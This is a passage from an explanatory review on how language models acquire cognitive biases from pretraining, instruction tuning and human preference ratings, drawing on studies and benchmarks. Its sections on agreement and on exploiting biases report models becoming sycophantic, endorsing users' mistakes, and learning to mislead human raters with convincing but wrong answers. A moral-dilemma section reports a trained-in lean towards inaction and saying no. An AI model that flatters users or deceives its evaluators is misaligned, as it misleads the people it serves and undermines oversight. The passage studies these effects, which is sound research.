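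Lampinen's team tested Google's Chinchilla and PaLM 2 models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, all now several generations old. Every model, like the human participants, judged such arguments more accurately when the believability of the conclusion pointed to the right answer. Problems that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models. On a simpler task, which asked what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, neither people nor models showed a significant effect of believability.

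The third test was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to choose the cards that could reveal a violation. The correct choices are D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. Earlier studies had found that people do much better when the rule is familiar, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol. Lampinen and colleagues found a significant advantage for realistic rules in people and in three of the five models, and a marginal one in the other two.

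Some of these models had only been pretrained, and the instruction-tuned ones did not show consistently stronger or weaker effects. Pretraining alone can therefore produce this bias. The models may have copied bad arguments that people wrote, or they may have learned that most text is believable, so favouring a believable continuation usually improves the prediction. In the second case, deleting every bad argument from the training text would not remove the bias.

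In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) again found content effects, this time in ten newer models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The table shows how often one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, judged validity correctly when it had to answer immediately.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
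| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

Believability helped by 39.1 points in the first row and hurt by 30.5 points in the second, which makes the average content effect 34.8 points. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the effect fell to 9.6 points. In Qwen3-14B, a model trained to reason at length, the effect fell from 21.3 points to 1.4.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning makes the prompt look more like a logic textbook, so the drop may have occurred because the models switched to imitating a more careful writer. They could therefore have been copying human mistakes before, even if extra working alone should not remove an error learned from text.

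Bertolazzi and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. They subtracted a model's average activity when it called an argument invalid from its average when it called one valid, which gave a direction in the model's internal space. They did the same for statements the model called true or false. The two directions had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Adding the "true" direction to a model's activity could change its verdict from "invalid" to "valid", and models whose directions were more alike had stronger content effects. This explains how a model mixes up believability with validity, though either of the two origins could have led to it.

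Content effects were still a concern in 2026, when SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, made them part of one task's score. The organisers divided each system's accuracy by a penalty that grew with its content effect, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes one entry.

### The swapping experiment

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining on bias from those of later training by swapping the instruction data between models. Comparing finished models is not enough to separate these effects, because the models usually differ in both pretraining and later training. Finding a bias after pretraining also does not show how much the later stages change it.

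Itzhak's team used two pretrained models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of dialogues, and T5's had tuned it on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak's team trained each model on each collection separately. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of the newly trained weights, for twelve models in total. To reduce computation, they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

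They then tested the models for 32 biases, 30 of them from a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues with 1,000 test cases per bias. Each test compares a model's answers to two versions of a question. In one test of anchoring, the model plays a manager who decides what share of some equipment to allocate to a project, and one version first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model shifted in the direction people usually do and a negative score means it shifted the opposite way.

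Chance strongly affected some scores. Three copies of OLMo, trained on Tulu-2 with different seeds, scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. A researcher who trained only one copy could have reported either a clear bias or its reverse. Averages over the three seeds were more reliable. Across all the biases, they correlated with the scores of the original instruction-tuned versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

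Itzhak and colleagues compared whole patterns by treating each model's 32 scores as a single point in space and measuring how well different groupings fitted the points. The silhouette score in the table ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when models are closer to their own group than to the other group.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
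| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping by pretrained model fits best, but even these groups overlap heavily. Models with different pretrained bases were only about 12% further apart than models with the same base. In a finer comparison of scores for individual scenarios, the instruction data also had a statistically significant effect, though it was again smaller than the effect of the pretrained model.

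The clearest case is belief bias (the content effect) in judgments of valid arguments. All six models built on OLMo had negative scores and all six built on T5 had positive ones, regardless of the instruction data used to train them. The overall pattern also appeared in six models that other developers had built on Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

These results show that instruction data alone do not determine a model's biases. They are weaker evidence that the biases came from human text, because OLMo and T5 differ in more than their pretraining text. T5 is larger, has a different architecture, and learned by filling gaps in text instead of always predicting the next word. Llama2 and Mistral are more alike, which makes the second comparison valuable despite its small size.

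It is also uncertain whether the biases existed before instruction tuning. Itzhak's team reported six scores for the untuned models across three bias measures, and only one differed significantly from zero. The team suggests that pretraining creates a latent bias that later training brings out. However, the untuned OLMo and T5 scored only 28.6% and 23.0% on a four-option knowledge exam, where guessing gives 25%. Their neutral bias scores may only mean that they could not follow the questions.

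The experiment used small, older models because this kind of work requires open data and affordable repeated training. None of the twelve models had preference or reasoning training, so the experiment cannot show how much of an inherited pattern remains after those stages in current systems.

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo-3-7B after pretraining and after each of three later training stages. They asked it for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly, and looked for favourites, meaning answers it gave at least 20 times out of 30. They then put each question into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Favourites that persisted after this rewording appeared on 9.8% of questions after pretraining and 12.6% after the last stage. The share of questions with a favourite tied to one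 wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%.

The result suggests a way to reconcile conflicting findings, although a fondness for monarch butterflies is not a classic cognitive bias. Pretraining may set most of a model's stable leanings, while later training adds many that depend on how someone asks. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) similarly found in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that the components that lead a model to follow a user's wrong suggestion already exist after pretraining, and that later training changes when and how strongly they act.

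The division does not hold for every kind of bias. According to *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), models acquire the tendency to favour one side in geopolitical disputes during post-training. Pretraining can still influence this bias indirectly, because reward models usually start from pretrained models too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that some reward models built on Llama and Gemma still favoured different values after training on more than 630,000 preferences.

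### Learning from what people do

Many systems learn from behaviour instead of text. A recommender system, which decides what films or posts to show someone, usually treats a click as a sign of what the person wants. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes this as predicting one thing while hoping for another. Its example is a program that learns to predict the diagnoses a radiologist makes in the moment, when its developers want her considered judgment.

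In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether models pick up more bias from choices people make in a hurry. They studied favouritism towards one's own group, which is a social prejudice. But they judge choices against what a person would choose after careful thought, so the mechanism could apply to any bias that is stronger in snap decisions.

In their first experiment, 981 people chose four films from a list of recommendations. The researchers gave each recommendation a randomly chosen name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. In the rushed condition, people had five minutes, a warning that this was not much time, and a clock counting down in milliseconds. In the other condition, they had 15 minutes and a slower clock. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their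 own group. For unhurried participants, the difference was 1.4 points and only marginally significant.

The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same set of other participants. The algorithm trained on rushed choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher than the rest, and the other placed them about one position higher.

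A second experiment with 753 white men gave a similar result for the algorithms, with gaps of 3.3 and 1.9 positions. This evidence is less straightforward because the participants' own choices showed no significant favouritism in either condition, and the estimated favouritism was slightly smaller in the rushed group. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many choices, which removes some of the noise that hides a small bias in the raw data.

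Ranking can also enlarge a bias. If people click on 21% of one group's posts and 20% of another's, and the posts are otherwise alike, an algorithm that ranks by expected clicks puts every post from the first group above every post from the second. Similarly, if a language model always gives the most probable answer, an answer that is only slightly more frequent than the alternatives can become the only one it gives.

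The team also audited Facebook, where they could observe the rankings but not the algorithms. They compared News Feed, which orders posts, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a survey, users reported thinking more carefully about adding friends than about interacting with posts. Among 662 American users, News Feed placed posts from people of the user's own race 1.19 positions higher than other posts the user had rated equally. The researchers found no such gap in the friend suggestions. An audit of 200 users in India, which examined religion instead of race, showed a similar pattern, but its estimate for friend suggestions was much less precise. The two algorithms differ in many other ways, so the audits are weaker evidence about hurried behaviour than the film experiments.

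A biased ranking can also skew the next round of data. For a smaller group of American users, own-group posts made up 44.7% of the ten posts they said they most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that News Feed showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. An algorithm trained on those reactions would learn from data more lopsided than the users' stated preferences.

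Much written text is closer to the deliberate end of this range, because writing a paragraph takes longer than clicking and the author can revise it. This may keep some snap judgments out of language models, although much online writing is hasty.

### What text leaves out

Biases that show mainly in action, attention or memory leave little trace in writing. An employee who never changes the default settings of her pension shows a preference for the status quo, but she writes nothing about it that a model could learn from. Someone who reads only the top of a list usually does not write that she skipped the rest. A witness may write down a distorted memory, but a reader can recognize the distortion only if he also knows what happened.

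Psychology books describe many of these biases, but descriptions do not affect a model in the same way as examples. A model trained on descriptions of status quo bias can define it and can play a character who has it. To absorb the bias by imitation, it would need many texts in which writers actually favour the existing option. Behavioural records can supply examples that text lacks. Agan and colleagues mention platforms that may record how long a user hovers over a post before scrolling on, which hardly anyone would think to write about.

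The Wason task offers a little evidence on this point. Matching bias is the tendency to choose D and 3, the two cards named in the rule, and it shows in the cards people pick. The models that Lampinen's team tested made fewer matching errors than people did, which we would expect if text conveys the habit poorly. But they more often made the mistake of choosing cards such as F, to which the rule does not apply. Some models' errors looked more human under a different scoring method, so the difference is not firmly established.

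Most tests of language models provide little evidence about biases that show only in where people look or what they forget, because such biases are hard to turn into written questions. Malberg and colleagues, for example, ranked 188 biases by how often management research discussed them, then took the top 30 that they could test in a language model.

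## How human ratings add or strengthen biases

In preference training, a language model learns to produce the answers that raters choose. It can pick up a bias in those choices even if the bias is rare in written text. For example, an encyclopedia article does not flatter its reader, but a rater comparing two answers to her own question may prefer the flattering one.

### Why a consistent lean looks like quality

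To turn raters' choices between two answers into scores, developers commonly use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. The number β sets how closely choices follow the rewards. When β is near zero, raters choose almost at random, and when it is large, they nearly always choose the answer with the higher reward. A reward model learns the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

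The formula allows for raters' mistakes, but only as noise. It has no term for mistakes that all go the same way. Suppose a user asks about her business plan, and an accurate answer is truly better than a flattering one by 0.5. Raters like flattery enough to add 1.0 to the flattering answer, and β is 1. They then choose as if the accurate answer were worse by 0.5:

P(accurate preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^0.5) ≈ 38%

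Without their bias toward flattery, raters would have chosen the less flattering answer about 62% of the time, instead of 38%. The reward model is trained only on their choices, and a score gap of −0.5 best fits a 38% share, so it learns to score the flattering answer higher.

Adding more raters makes the accurate answer less likely to win. With five raters, it wins a majority by chance about 28% of the time, but with 101 raters the probability falls below 1%. More consistent raters don't help either, since at β = 4 each rater chooses the accurate answer only 12% of the time.

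Raters' biases do less damage when they point in opposite directions than when most raters share the same one. If half the raters add 1.0 to their score for the flattering answer and the other half add 1.0 to their score for the accurate one, the accurate answer wins about 60% of comparisons, and the reward model correctly ranks it higher.

### From scores to behaviour

Developers then adjust the language model towards answers with high rewards, while penalising it for moving too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step, in which

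new probability ∝ old probability × e^(strength × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the strength is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. In the table, the model starts out giving the flattering answer 20% of the time, and the rewards come from the example above.

| Strength of training | Flattering answers, raters lean | Flattering answers, no lean |
| --- | --- | --- |
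| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 13% |
| 4 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.2% |

Human ratings can strengthen a bias as well as pass it on. Raters chose the flattering answer 62% of the time, but a model trained hard enough on their ratings gives it almost always. If the model had given the flattering answer only 0.1% of the time before training, training at a strength of 4 would raise this to 0.7%, so a model that is already sure of the right answer has some protection.

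Shapira and colleagues also show that raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without teaching a model to agree more. Under weak training, the effect depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. The average log-odds is then slightly negative, so the reward model gives corrections higher rewards on average. Under strong training, a few answers with extremely high rewards can dominate the result, so a model may become less flattering at first and more flattering later.

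### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm a user's view even when the facts or sound judgment contradict it. In 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five assistants of the time did this across four kinds of task. They also found, in existing human comparisons of answers, that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. When OpenAI withdrew an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it attributed the flattery to putting too much weight on short-term feedback.

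Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models pass on this preference for agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

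The researchers then drew several answers from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more frequent on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and rarer on the others. These reward models scored the correction higher on most questions, so preference training does not teach flattery everywhere. Even so, a model fully trained with such rewards agreed with users' mistakes more often overall than it had before that training. One weakness of the test is that the 128 answers were written to order, and an answer written to endorse a mistake may read differently from one that a model gives unprompted.

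Raters might favor sycophantic answers for at least two reasons. A rater may like an answer that feels supportive and spares the user embarrassment, or may share the user's mistaken belief and choose the answer that seems true. The second reason should matter most when users rate the answers to their own prompts, as they do with the thumbs-up buttons in chatbots. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that independent raters would produce less sycophantic models, though they did not test this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes changes in the rater's own state as a separate source of error that training could absorb and amplify.

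### Familiar wording and a confident tone

People tend to like what is familiar and easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argued in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that this affects ratings too. They compared pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and found that raters tended to prefer the one to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability, which is a measure of how typical its wording is.

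Under the formula for training, even a mild preference of this kind can make a model repetitive. Suppose a model knows four equally good jokes and tells them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The raters' preference adds half the logarithm of a joke's probability to its reward, and the strength of training is 4. Each new probability is then proportional to the cube of the old one, so the model tells the jokes 64%, 27%, 8% and 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model for several answers along with their probabilities restored some of the lost variety, so the model had apparently retained the rarer answers after training, even though it seldom gave them.

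A rater who can't check an answer may also rely on how sure it sounds. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that reward models gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of quality. Training on such scores rewards a model for claiming to be sure.

However, raters are not always to blame for poor calibration after post-training. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions, but matched it much less closely after post-training. Even perfectly accurate rewards could have this effect. For example, a model might give one answer a 70% chance of being right and another 30%, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it chooses answers in proportion to these chances, its average reward is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If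 it always chooses the likelier answer, its average reward is 0.7. Training therefore pushes the probability of that answer towards 100%, although it is still right only 70% of the time. Pretraining does not have this effect, because its penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies.

### Optimism

People often overestimate the chance that things will go well, and a cheerful answer may please raters. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 models on 60 situations, such as a student taking an exam. Each model estimated the probability of success and, in a separate question, the probability of failure. The score, in percentage points, is

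skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Fourteen models scored between +4.2 and +16.6, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic. Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7. On control questions that stated the probability, every model repeated it correctly and the skew disappeared.

Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven pretrained models with their post-trained versions. Scores fell after post-training in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and rose in all four from Meta's Llama family. The table shows two pairs from each family.

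| Model | Skew after pretraining | Skew after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |

Post-training clearly affects bias here, but not always in the same direction. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that this may be because Llama's training gave more weight to helpfulness and Qwen's to truthfulness. The comparison is less reliable for the 70B Llama model because only about 60% of the pretrained version's answers were usable.

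It is more doubtful that the score measures optimism. The score is the sum of the model's estimates for success and failure, minus 100. A model that gives success 70% and failure 45% scores +15, but it has overstated one or both, and the score doesn't indicate which. A model that gives 80% and 20% when the true chances are 60% and 40% is plainly optimistic, yet it scores zero. Cho and Koshiyama note that GPT-5.4-mini, with a skew of +13.1, inflates both probabilities. Their results are good evidence that post-training changes how consistent a model's probabilities are, but much weaker evidence that it makes models optimistic.

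*SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on 327 research proposals with those of experts, and finds that models are too ready to call a proposal sound. To see whether training for agreeable answers was responsible, the paper tests Qwen3.5-35B before and after instruction tuning. With an ordinary prompt, the two versions were almost indistinguishable, so in this model at least, the optimism was there before the tuning. A harsher prompt that told them to be critical caused the opposite error, with the pretrained version recognising only 3.4% of the sound proposals and the tuned version 17.2%.

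### Inaction in moral dilemmas

Omission bias is people's tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that language models can show this bias more strongly than people do.

In the first study, researchers gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Thirteen were moral dilemmas in which a moral rule conflicted with a weighing of costs and benefits, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*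 (Dolan, 2025) reports that this held whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so respect for rules does not explain it.

The models were more altruistic than people in the group problems, but they favored inaction there too. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, according to figures in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. A model that advises someone to stay in a hated job that helps many people might therefore seem selfless only because staying requires no action.

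The second study, with 474 people, separated a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Suppose a roommate needs help while you are on an important call. Someone who would help says yes to "Do you leave the call?" and no to "Do you stay on the call?" Most of the models leaned towards "no" in both wordings, so their advice changed with the question. People did not show this bias. A third study repeated the comparison with 491 people and everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit, and the models again showed both biases. The gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models.

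In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments. Maier concludes that efforts to make the model behave well as a chatbot induced the biases. The Centaur result supports this conclusion, since it shows that tuning on human data does not automatically produce them.

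The fourth study covers only one family of models and does not separate preference training from instruction tuning, so human ratings are a plausible but unproven cause. If they are the cause, the training formula suggests how a mild human bias could become a strong one. If raters prefer inaction 55% of the time, a model that starts at 50% and trains at a strength of 10 ends up recommending it 88% of the time. Raters may also be judging the adviser rather than the dilemma. Someone who would act herself may still dislike a chatbot that tells a stranger to do something drastic. This would also help explain the preference for "no", which people's own answers don't show.

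*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 218 pairs of dilemmas in which the same outcome requires action in one version and inaction in the other. In one pair, the model decides whether to give a friend permission to put down a badly injured deer in the first version, and whether to stop the friend from doing so in the second. Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die in the second. Eight models answered "no" to both versions in 6% to 55% of pairs. In all three model families compared, the larger model had a lower rate. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and 11% with 70 billion.

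These rates don't estimate how often a model would show the bias in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed. Those dilemmas produced an average rate of about 30%, compared with 12% for the ones they discarded. "No" also means inaction in every question, so the test cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from the preference for "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. A low rate need not mean sound judgment either. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate at 6%, but it recommended acting in both versions of 23% of the pairs, which is just as inconsistent.

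Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that merely relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgments, and concluded that some earlier findings no longer held. The comparison with people in Cheung's studies is more robust than most, since its results held across three sets of dilemmas with varied wording.

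### Why later training and pretraining can both matter

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues had already linked cognitive biases to post-training in their 2024 paper *Instructed to Bias*. They tested models from the GPT, Mistral and T5 families for belief bias, the certainty effect (giving extra weight to an outcome because it is sure) and the decoy effect. In the decoy effect, for example, a shop adds a third phone that is worse than phone A in every respect, and more customers then choose A over phone B, although neither has changed. Instruction-tuned models generally showed these biases more strongly than models without instruction tuning.

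The 2024 paper's finding that instruction tuning makes models more biased is compatible with the later swapping experiment, in which a model's pattern of biases depended more on its pretrained base than on its instruction data. Suppose one pretrained model has a slight belief bias of +0.1 and another has −0.1, and that any instruction tuning triples the score. Both models become more biased, as in the 2024 paper, but whether a tuned model scores +0.3 or −0.3 depends on its base, not its instruction data.

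Tripling alone cannot explain the effect of post-training, because tripling a score never changes its sign, and in *OptimismBench* post-training moved Llama-3.2-1B from −33.7 to +7.3. The swapping experiment left out preference training, so it is not evidence against the idea that ratings can add a bias of their own. The relative importance of pretraining and later training probably depends on the bias. Belief bias is measurable in models that have only been pretrained, while the available evidence suggests that omission bias comes from later training.

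### Sharing a bias and exploiting one

If most raters wrongly believe that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, they reward answers that say so, and the model learns to repeat the error to everyone. If raters instead know the truth but like answers that agree with the user, the model learns to tell believers that cracking causes arthritis and sceptics that it does not. In this second case, the model has no fixed error about arthritis, and its answers earn high rewards by exploiting the raters' liking for agreement.

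A model can give the same wrong answer because it lacks the information or because it has the information and fails to use it, so a tester has to vary the question to find out which. If the model is right when the user expresses no view and wrong when she states a false one, it has the information. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy to exclude mistakes that a model would make without any hint of the user's opinion. They also point out that balancing the data politically would not solve the problem, because raters who reward agreement with users on both sides of a debate still teach the model to agree.

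Models trained on human ratings can learn to mislead raters as well as agree with them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in their 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on human-style preferences, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge the models' answers. Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming tasks. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead, but answers whose flaws were harder to spot scored better, so training made them more common.

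Choosing raters who know more about arthritis would correct the shared error, but it would do little to stop a model from getting higher ratings by agreeing with them. More careful raters would still miss flaws that they lack the time or skill to find. To catch those flaws, they need some way to check the answer itself, such as running the program or looking up the passage.

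## Which human biases current models show, lack or reverse

Training can pass on a human bias, strengthen it or leave it out, so researchers have to test finished models to find out which biases they have. Most models anchor, much as people do. Large models from 2023 and 2024 already avoided the human error on well-known probability puzzles such as the Linda problem, but they still made many human-like choices about money and risk. Two studies of framing and loss aversion found shifts in opposite directions, although both used questions from the same benchmark.

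### How the tests work

Most tests, like those in the swapping experiment, compare a model's answers to two versions of a question. The control version is neutral, and the treatment version adds something that sways people, such as an irrelevant number. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, scores the difference as

s = k × (treatment mean − control mean) / (n − 1)

The means are the model's average answers over repeated runs, and n is the number of options on the answer scale, so n − 1 is the largest possible change in an answer. The direction parameter k is 1 if the bias would raise a person's answer and −1 if it would lower it, so a positive score again means the model's answers shifted the way a person's would.

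Suppose a model plays a manager who has to choose a budget share from 11 options, and its average answer is option 5. When the question first asks whether the share should exceed 87%, the average rises to option 7. People's answers would also rise, so k is 1 and the score is 2/10 = 0.2. A drop from 5 to 3 would score −0.2, a reversed bias. The irrelevant number would still have changed the answer, so a reversed bias is just as inconsistent as an ordinary one of the same size.

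A model that scores 0.3 on one question and −0.3 on another averages zero, although the treatment changed both answers. To catch such cases, researchers also average the absolute values of the scores. Random scatter inflates this second average, because even a model unaffected by the treatment rarely gives the same mean twice. Neither average measures the quality of the answers, so a model that chose 0% for every budget would get a perfect score of zero.

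### Two large surveys

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 30,000 short cases about management decisions. The models could reason freely before they chose an option. Each bias appeared in at least some models, and most average scores were in the human direction, including those for framing (0.41), anchoring (0.39) and loss aversion (0.33).

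The averages were clearly negative for two biases, status quo bias and the disposition effect, which is investors' tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. In both cases, the models leaned towards change.

Models differed widely on some biases. Loss aversion ranged from about zero in Claude 3 Haiku to 0.73 in WizardLM-2 8x22B. Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between a model's overall bias and its size or general ability. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model, had surprisingly low bias scores, but it failed to choose any option in 33% of cases, so those scores are little evidence of good judgment.

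The team also scored a program that chose at random. Its scores averaged about zero, as expected, but their average absolute value was 0.54, higher than for any of the 20 models. Noise alone can therefore produce a large absolute score.

Malberg's scores are usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger answer, so they are not on the same scale as s. A move from 5 to 7 scores 2/7, or 0.29, and a move from 1 to 3 scores 2/3, or 0.67, while s is 0.2 for both moves.

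Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, counted biased answers instead of comparing two versions of a question. They worked with psychologists on 220 scenarios covering eight biases, varied the details automatically, and collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models. In one scenario, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon's patients survive more often (89%), so choosing the second surgeon counts as framing bias.

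The average share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the smallest models. Models did well on tests for confirmation and availability bias and worst on tests for representativeness. Bias fell as models grew to about 32 billion parameters, then levelled off.

This trend may partly reflect better reading comprehension. A model that guesses because it does not understand the question about the surgeons will give the biased answer half the time. Knipper and colleagues had no control version, so they cannot easily distinguish such guesses from a human-like bias. This may be why they found an effect of model size and Malberg's team did not.

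### Preferences and beliefs

Preference biases and belief biases may develop differently as models improve. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models six classic questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, 100 times each. They classified every response as rational, human-like (the error most people make) or other.

One preference question used a pair of money problems in which people take a sure gain but gamble to avoid a sure loss. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same choices as people every time, while Llama 3 70B always took the sure option in both problems. All four models also showed ambiguity aversion in every response, preferring bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds.

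The same four models did much better on beliefs. All of them always gave the rational answer to a version of the Linda problem and to a test of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. The table shows the number of questions on which more than half of a model's responses fell into the given class.

| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
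| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Compared with older models from the same companies, these four were about 27 percentage points more likely to give a human-like answer about preferences and about 41 points more likely to give a rational answer about beliefs. Bini and colleagues also compared them with smaller models of the same generation. The larger models were about 24 points more likely to give a rational answer about beliefs and about 33 points less likely to give one about preferences, but the increase in their human-like answers about preferences was not statistically significant. So the evidence that preferences become more human-like is stronger for newer models than for larger ones.

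A forecasting task gave a similar result for beliefs. The models saw a chart of a quantity that drifts back towards its average and predicted its next values. If a fifth of any deviation carries over to the next period, the correct forecast after a value 100 above average is 20 above average. People tend to expect too much of the deviation to last. The three smaller models that could read charts made the same mistake, while the three larger ones made short-term forecasts close to the correct ones. But even the larger models overestimated persistence when forecasting five periods ahead. They also did worse when the prompt explained how the process worked, although the same explanation had made no difference to people in the original experiment.

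Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, and that more data and computation help models find the right answer to questions that have one. This conjecture fits what is known about training, but they did not test it.

Their definition of a rational preference is also stricter than it needs to be. In the money problems, they counted a model as rational only if it chose the sure option in both versions. A model that gambled both times would have been just as consistent, but they would have classed it as "other".

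GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2022 and the other eleven models from 2023 and 2024, so the split between preferences and beliefs may not hold for current systems. The comparison by size is also uncertain because it treats GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published the size of either.

### Newer models and reversed biases

Kraishan tested seven newer models or model settings from four families: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and the thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3. He took five cases for each of six biases from Malberg's benchmark and ran every version ten times at each setting, for 12,350 calls. One of the six biases was escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing project because one has already invested in it.

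| Bias | Average s | 95% interval | Models leaning the human way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | 7 of 7 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | 1 of 7 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | 0 of 7 |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | 0 of 7 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | 0 of 7 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | 0 of 7 |

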